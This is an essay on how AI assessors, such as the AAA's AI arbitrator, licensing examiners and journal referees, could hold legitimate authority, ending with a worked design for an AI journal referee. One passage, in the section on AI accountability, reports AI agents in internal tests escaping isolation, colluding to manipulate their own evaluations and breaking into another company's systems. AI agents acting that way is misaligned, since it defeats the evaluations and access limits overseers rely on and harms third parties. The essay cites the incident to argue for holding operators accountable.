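In arbitration, the authority belongs to the two sides rather than an institution, and they lend it to an arbitrator they have chosen. That is why a Quebec court could annul an award whose reasoning it thought came from an AI tool. A licensing board has its own authority, but a legislature or court gave it that authority and may restrict its methods, as England's exams regulator does by forbidding boards to use AI as the sole marker. A journal is freer to choose its methods, but it is doubtful that an AI referee is merely a method.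 A scanner that marks exams applies an answer key somebody wrote, whereas an AI referee's judgment of whether a paper is important partly determines what the journal is for, and perhaps nobody at the journal chose that answer.

Stone and Mittelstadt make a more general version of this last point. They accept that a company with the legal power to hire people or price insurance may not need new permission to automate those decisions. But automation often lets outside experts make policy choices, or changes the power itself. They think this creates a new relationship that the old authority doesn't cover. When American courts began using COMPAS, the company that built it gained an influence over people's liberty that had belonged to the state. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees, because such systems operate inside institutions that were already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply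 that what matters is who has power over whom, not how coercive the institution is.

They seem right about COMPAS, but their view needs a limit, since boards often change their methods and nobody thinks a new marking scheme needs legislation. One workable limit is to require that the institution itself make the choices the system applies. Suppose an AI assessor examines 1,000 surgeons. At one pass mark it wrongly fails 40 competent surgeons and passes 10 dangerous ones. At a lower mark it still makes 50 mistakes, but it fails 10 competent surgeons and passes 40 dangerous ones. The assessor's verdicts can inherit the board's authority if the board picks the mark, but if it just accepts the vendor's default, the vendor has set licensing policy without being asked to.

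### Delegation by an institution that stays liable

An AI assessor could acquire authority from an institution that lets it make decisions, adopts those decisions as its own, and accepts liability for mistakes. Australia's Migration Act does much of this by treating a computer program's decisions as the minister's.

But being willing to pay for harm doesn't entitle anyone to cause it. An insured neighbour still needs your permission to drive across your lawn. Similarly, when the passenger on the train marked the bar examination script, her offer to pay for any errors didn't mean that the candidate had officially passed.

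Defenders of delegation can reply that liability is meant to keep an institution accountable for the work it delegates, not to give it standing. The institution must already have standing, as well as the permission to delegate required by the rule against sub-delegation. Delegation could therefore work for a board whose statute allows automated marking, but not for a website that simply starts issuing verdicts.

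### Consent and the AI arbitrator

Parties to an arbitration can authorize an AI assessor themselves. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) began offering an AI arbitrator, which Mayer Brown (2025) describes as the first tool deployed by a major arbitral institution to generate awards. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and first offered it for two-party construction disputes argued entirely in writing.

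The American Arbitration Association's web page *AI Arbitrator* describes a process in which each side submits its arguments and evidence, and an AI summarises them for the parties to correct. The AI then sets out the key issues, analyses them and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews each stage. Under the Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. Filing a claim costs $2,500. The award is binding unless the parties agree at the start to make it advisory.

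The parties agree to rules under which the AI makes "a preliminary decision" that a human reviews, validates and finalises, although the web page states that the AI doesn't decide cases. The AI also selects the human from the AAA's roster, but the AAA will replace that person if a party objects on grounds such as bias.

This consent largely removes the objection that defeated the award in the ARIHQ case, because the parties know that an AI will write the first draft. But they have also agreed to a human review, and they can't easily find out whether they got one. They never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator changed anything. They promise not to call the arbitrator to testify, and neither the arbitrator nor the AAA is liable for mistakes. After the award, the arbitrator may correct a miscalculation but not reconsider the claims.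 Human arbitrators usually have similar protection, but they don't usually check an AI's draft. The AAA could help by publishing how often its arbitrators change the draft.

*The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the AAA's tool had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA's web page cites "early results" of cases that finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less, but does not give the number of cases. *The AI Arbitrator* repeats much the same figures while reporting no awards, so they may have started as forecasts. The AAA planned to extend the tool to other kinds of dispute later that year, according to the law firm Dechert. It is also unclear how much automation American law allows. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) calls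 this a novel question under a century-old federal arbitration law.

Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent can justify many automated decisions, because consent must be informed and voluntary. Few people understand how these systems work, and some don't know that one is assessing them. A defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and a family may live too far from the one school that doesn't use an admissions algorithm. Poorer people tend to have the fewest alternatives, so their consent provides the weakest justification. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent is suitable, at best, for low-stakes decisions.

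The AI arbitrator meets this standard fairly well, since a party that refuses it gets an ordinary AAA arbitration. It would do worse if large contractors wrote it into the contracts they offer to small firms that badly need the work. And an agreement between a surgeon and a licensing board could not justify an AI examiner to patients, who have not agreed to it.

### A track record that has to stay good

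An AI assessor might instead earn its authority by performing well. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes this for editors of journals run by AI agents. The journal would record each editorial decision and the reasons for it, and independent appeals could overturn the decision.

Audits can support such a record, but they provide limited evidence. If a licensing board rechecks 200 random verdicts and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1.5 per cent. Among 10,000 candidates, nearly 150 verdicts could still be wrong. Audits also work better for arithmetic than for judgments of importance, because the board needs a way to tell which verdicts were wrong.

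A good record can also go out of date as people learn to please the assessor. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, found good evidence that authors can manipulate AI reviewers, but much less direct evidence of how authors adapt after journals introduce safeguards. A journal can respond by auditing current submissions, changing its tests often and suspending the assessor when its results worsen.

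Törnberg also sees a risk that performance measures will reward conformity, and that promoting evaluators who did well before will concentrate power in a few of them. An evaluator with a good record still has to be appointed. An institution with standing can use the record to justify its choice, and withdraw the appointment if the record gets worse.

### Authorisation by the public

Stone and Mittelstadt also consider two ways the public could justify automated decisions. One is public reason, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Its defenders must therefore appeal to beliefs that citizens share, not to one group's religion or philosophy.

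Stone and Mittelstadt think shared beliefs can settle basic questions, such as whether citizens have equal rights, but seldom the details of an automated system. For example, reasonable people disagree about how to weigh detaining someone harmless against releasing someone who will commit another crime. They accept that shared reasons may justify more in a group with much in common, such as a profession. A mathematics journal could probably use such reasons to justify an AI proof checker to all its authors. This would be harder for a psychology journal whose authors disagree about what makes an experiment worth publishing.

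Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens an equal say in who holds power and within what limits. A parliament authorises insurance companies by setting capital requirements and banning discrimination, without fixing anyone's premium. It could authorise AI assessors in a similar way, without citizens voting on algorithms. Real democracies never give everyone equal influence, but they think legitimacy comes in degrees, so imperfect authorisation is still worth having.

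Policy is harder to separate from technical detail than the insurance comparison suggests. By adjusting a threshold, a developer can decide how to weigh the detention of harmless people against future crimes, a choice that Stone and Mittelstadt themselves use as an example of reasonable disagreement. The two pass marks for surgeons raise the same problem. A legislature could address it by requiring a public body to set and publish such thresholds, though legislators would first have to know which ones matter.

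Even explicit authorisation would not make every use of the power acceptable. Lazar (2024) holds in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that power must also serve justified ends and follow legitimate procedures. Authorising DOGE would therefore not have been enough to justify cancelling the humanities grants.

Journals have no electorate, but many belong to learned societies, whose members could vote on whether to use an AI referee and what it may judge.

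### An AI that answers for itself

Under all these proposals, a person or an organisation answers for the AI. To be accountable in its own right by Bovens's definition, an AI assessor would have to face consequences, and it is hard to say what these would be.

A sanction would have to leave the AI worse off in a way that it takes into account when it judges. Deleting one copy hardly does this if thousands of others keep running. Retraining might improve its verdicts, but recalibrating a scale also improves its readings, and that isn't usually considered a punishment.

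An AI assessor would need something of its own to lose in order to have a stake. Suppose it must deposit $10,000 and forfeits $100 whenever an appeal overturns one of its verdicts. If its developer provided the money and will top it up, the developer has the stake.

A reputation requires a lasting identity, which a human referee keeps even while becoming more careful over the years. A developer can replace an AI referee's model, instructions and tools overnight and keep the name. Törnberg concludes that accountability has to rest with the people or organisations that operate AI agents, because anyone can copy, replace or reconfigure the agents.

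Courts fine companies, which have no feelings, and the fines work because owners and managers lose money. But an AI that owned property, kept a stable identity and planned around its losses might respond to a fine whether or not it felt anything, and that would seem to satisfy Bovens's definition.

Giving an AI assessor something to lose might also be dangerous, because it would then have a motive to hide its mistakes. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to learn how the evaluation worked. They did this even though they had no deposits or careers to protect. Until institutions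 can reliably keep AI systems from interfering with their own audits, it seems safer to hold the operators accountable.

### How much authority each role needs

Many uses of AI assessors need much less authority than a judge has. How much they need depends mostly on what the person being assessed can do about a mistake.

| Role | What the judged person can do about a mistake | What the role needs |
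|---|---|---|
| Private feedback | Ignore it | Enough accuracy to be worth reading |
| Triage | Ask for a human reader, if the institution allows this | Accuracy in clear cases, and a check on what it turns away |
| One vote among several | Hope that the other voters disagree | Permission to vote, and errors that differ from the other voters' |
| Final decision with appeal | Take it to someone who can change it | Standing, tested accuracy, and an independent person to hear appeals |
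| Final decision without appeal | Nothing | Low stakes, or the free consent of everyone it seriously affects |

Even feedback can influence what people do. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that tools meant only to inform human reviewers will steer future research, because authors will work on whatever the tools reward. They may, for instance, preregister more studies and put less effort into theory or exploratory work. This is a reason for journals to consult their fields about what the tools check, but not to withhold feedback from authors who want it.

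Triage can amount to a final decision. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 200 of them good, and an AI assessor rejects 500, including 5 per cent of the good ones. No editor reads those ten good papers, and the editors won't know they were rejected unless they check. If they read a random 50 of the rejected papers, they should find about one of the ten. Letting any author insist on a human reader would help more, as long as not every author did so.

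An AI could also gain substantial influence from a single vote. If two human referees disagreed about 23 per cent of papers, as the two NeurIPS committees did in 2021, an AI with the third vote would decide all of those cases. Adding several AI voters would not dilute its influence much if they made similar judgments. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0 per cent of their points, compared with 3.1 per cent for pairs of humans.

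Tennis players can accept an electronic line call that nobody may appeal because a wrong call loses them only a point and they know the rule before the match. Few licensing decisions, if any, seem to meet both conditions.

### Designs that limit a verdict's weight

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang and colleagues propose four principles to limit how much any reviewer's verdict counts, whether the reviewer is a human or an AI. Whoever writes a critique should not also turn it into a score or recommendation. Someone else should check an influential judgment before it reaches the final discussion. The judgment should remain open to challenge and reversal. If a judgment affects a decision but later proves poorly supported, the record should show both the judgment and its correction.

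The check is narrower than a second review. It covers whether the paper supports the reviewer's claim, whether the reviewer has understood the paper, and whether the problem is serious enough to justify its effect on the decision. For example, a reviewer may be right that an author mislabelled a graph but wrong to recommend rejection because of it.

Wang and colleagues describe one way an AI assessor could acquire authority, using two tracks. In the first, an AI writes a critique without a score, and humans record where they agree, where they disagree and what it missed. In the second, humans write the critiques, and an AI gives each critique the score that best fits its text and checks the evidence. An editor sees the results of both tracks and decides.

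Wang and colleagues tried the design on one borderline paper, with four human supervisors and ChatGPT-5.1. All four supervisors said that checking the AI's critique was easier than ordinary reviewing. Two chose to consult the manuscript, which suggests that the other two judged the critique without reading the paper. Skipping the paper would make the task easier, but a supervisor who hasn't read it can't notice much of what the critique has missed. The trial shows that a conference could run such a process, and they don't claim more.

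Törnberg would go further and separate judgments of evidence from judgments of importance, which journals usually make together. A journal would publish any finding that meets its standard of evidence, and use judgments of importance only to rank findings and direct attention. This would remove much of an AI editor's power to exclude work on grounds that nobody can verify. He would also draw reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and have them record their views before seeing anyone else's. Operators would earn the right to submit papers by providing adequate reviews. Humans would keep authority over the goals of the research and the risks it may take.

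Törnberg already runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents. It implements several of these ideas, keeps a public log of its decisions and holds operators responsible. He presents his principles as hypotheses and proposes testing them by giving matched groups of AI agents different rules. The results might not carry over to journals with human authors, because people have careers and can hold grudges.

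King and Worthington, who found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts, think AI could help existing journals publish faster, make reviewing less adversarial and improve the experience of editors and authors. They also see "concerning downsides", and they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewing. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* is more cautious, recommending that journals use AI only for tasks they can validate, let authors respond, leave final judgments to humans, and run pilots that measure how AI affects accuracy and the treatment of novel work.

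### A journal with an AI referee

Suppose a medical society's journal receives 2,000 papers a year and combines these ideas. Its AI referee reports only errors and omissions, gives no score, and must link each serious objection to a specific passage or calculation. If an author contests an objection, an independent statistician decides whether it stands. The editors judge each paper's importance and make every final decision.

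An author submits a trial of a blood pressure drug. An AI referee objects that she has counted 40 patients twice. She replies that her supplementary file shows these patients came back for a second visit. A statistician reads the file and removes the objection, so the editor never considers it.

The journal can test the AI referee by planting errors in copies of papers, and by changing only the authors' university to see whether the report changes. It should repeat these tests as authors learn what the referee looks for. Because the AI doesn't judge importance, it matters less that there is no ground truth for importance.

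Accountability rests with the editor, who has to explain each rejection, and with the journal, which keeps a record of the model, its instructions and the files it received. If authors contest 150 objections a year and the statistician spends four hours on each, the work takes 600 hours. Having two human referees spend five hours each on every paper would take 20,000 hours. The journal can therefore give a careful human hearing to the authors who ask for one.

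An AI referee for a society's journal can get its authority from the society. The members elect the editors, the editors approve the AI's instructions, and authors learn about the arrangement before they submit. Readers need to know too, because "peer-reviewed" suggests to most of them that human experts checked the whole paper.

The AI can't offer reciprocity, since it will never have a paper of its own at stake. The editors can offer some by sending their own papers through the same process, with someone else making the decisions. That gives them a reason to notice if the AI is producing 30 trivial objections per paper. Reciprocity matters little for finding errors, which is all the AI does here.

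This authority would not extend to other uses of the referee's reports. The society approved the referee only for choosing papers, and the author agreed only to that use. If her hospital wanted to use the reports to help decide whether to promote her, it would need its own grounds for relying on them.
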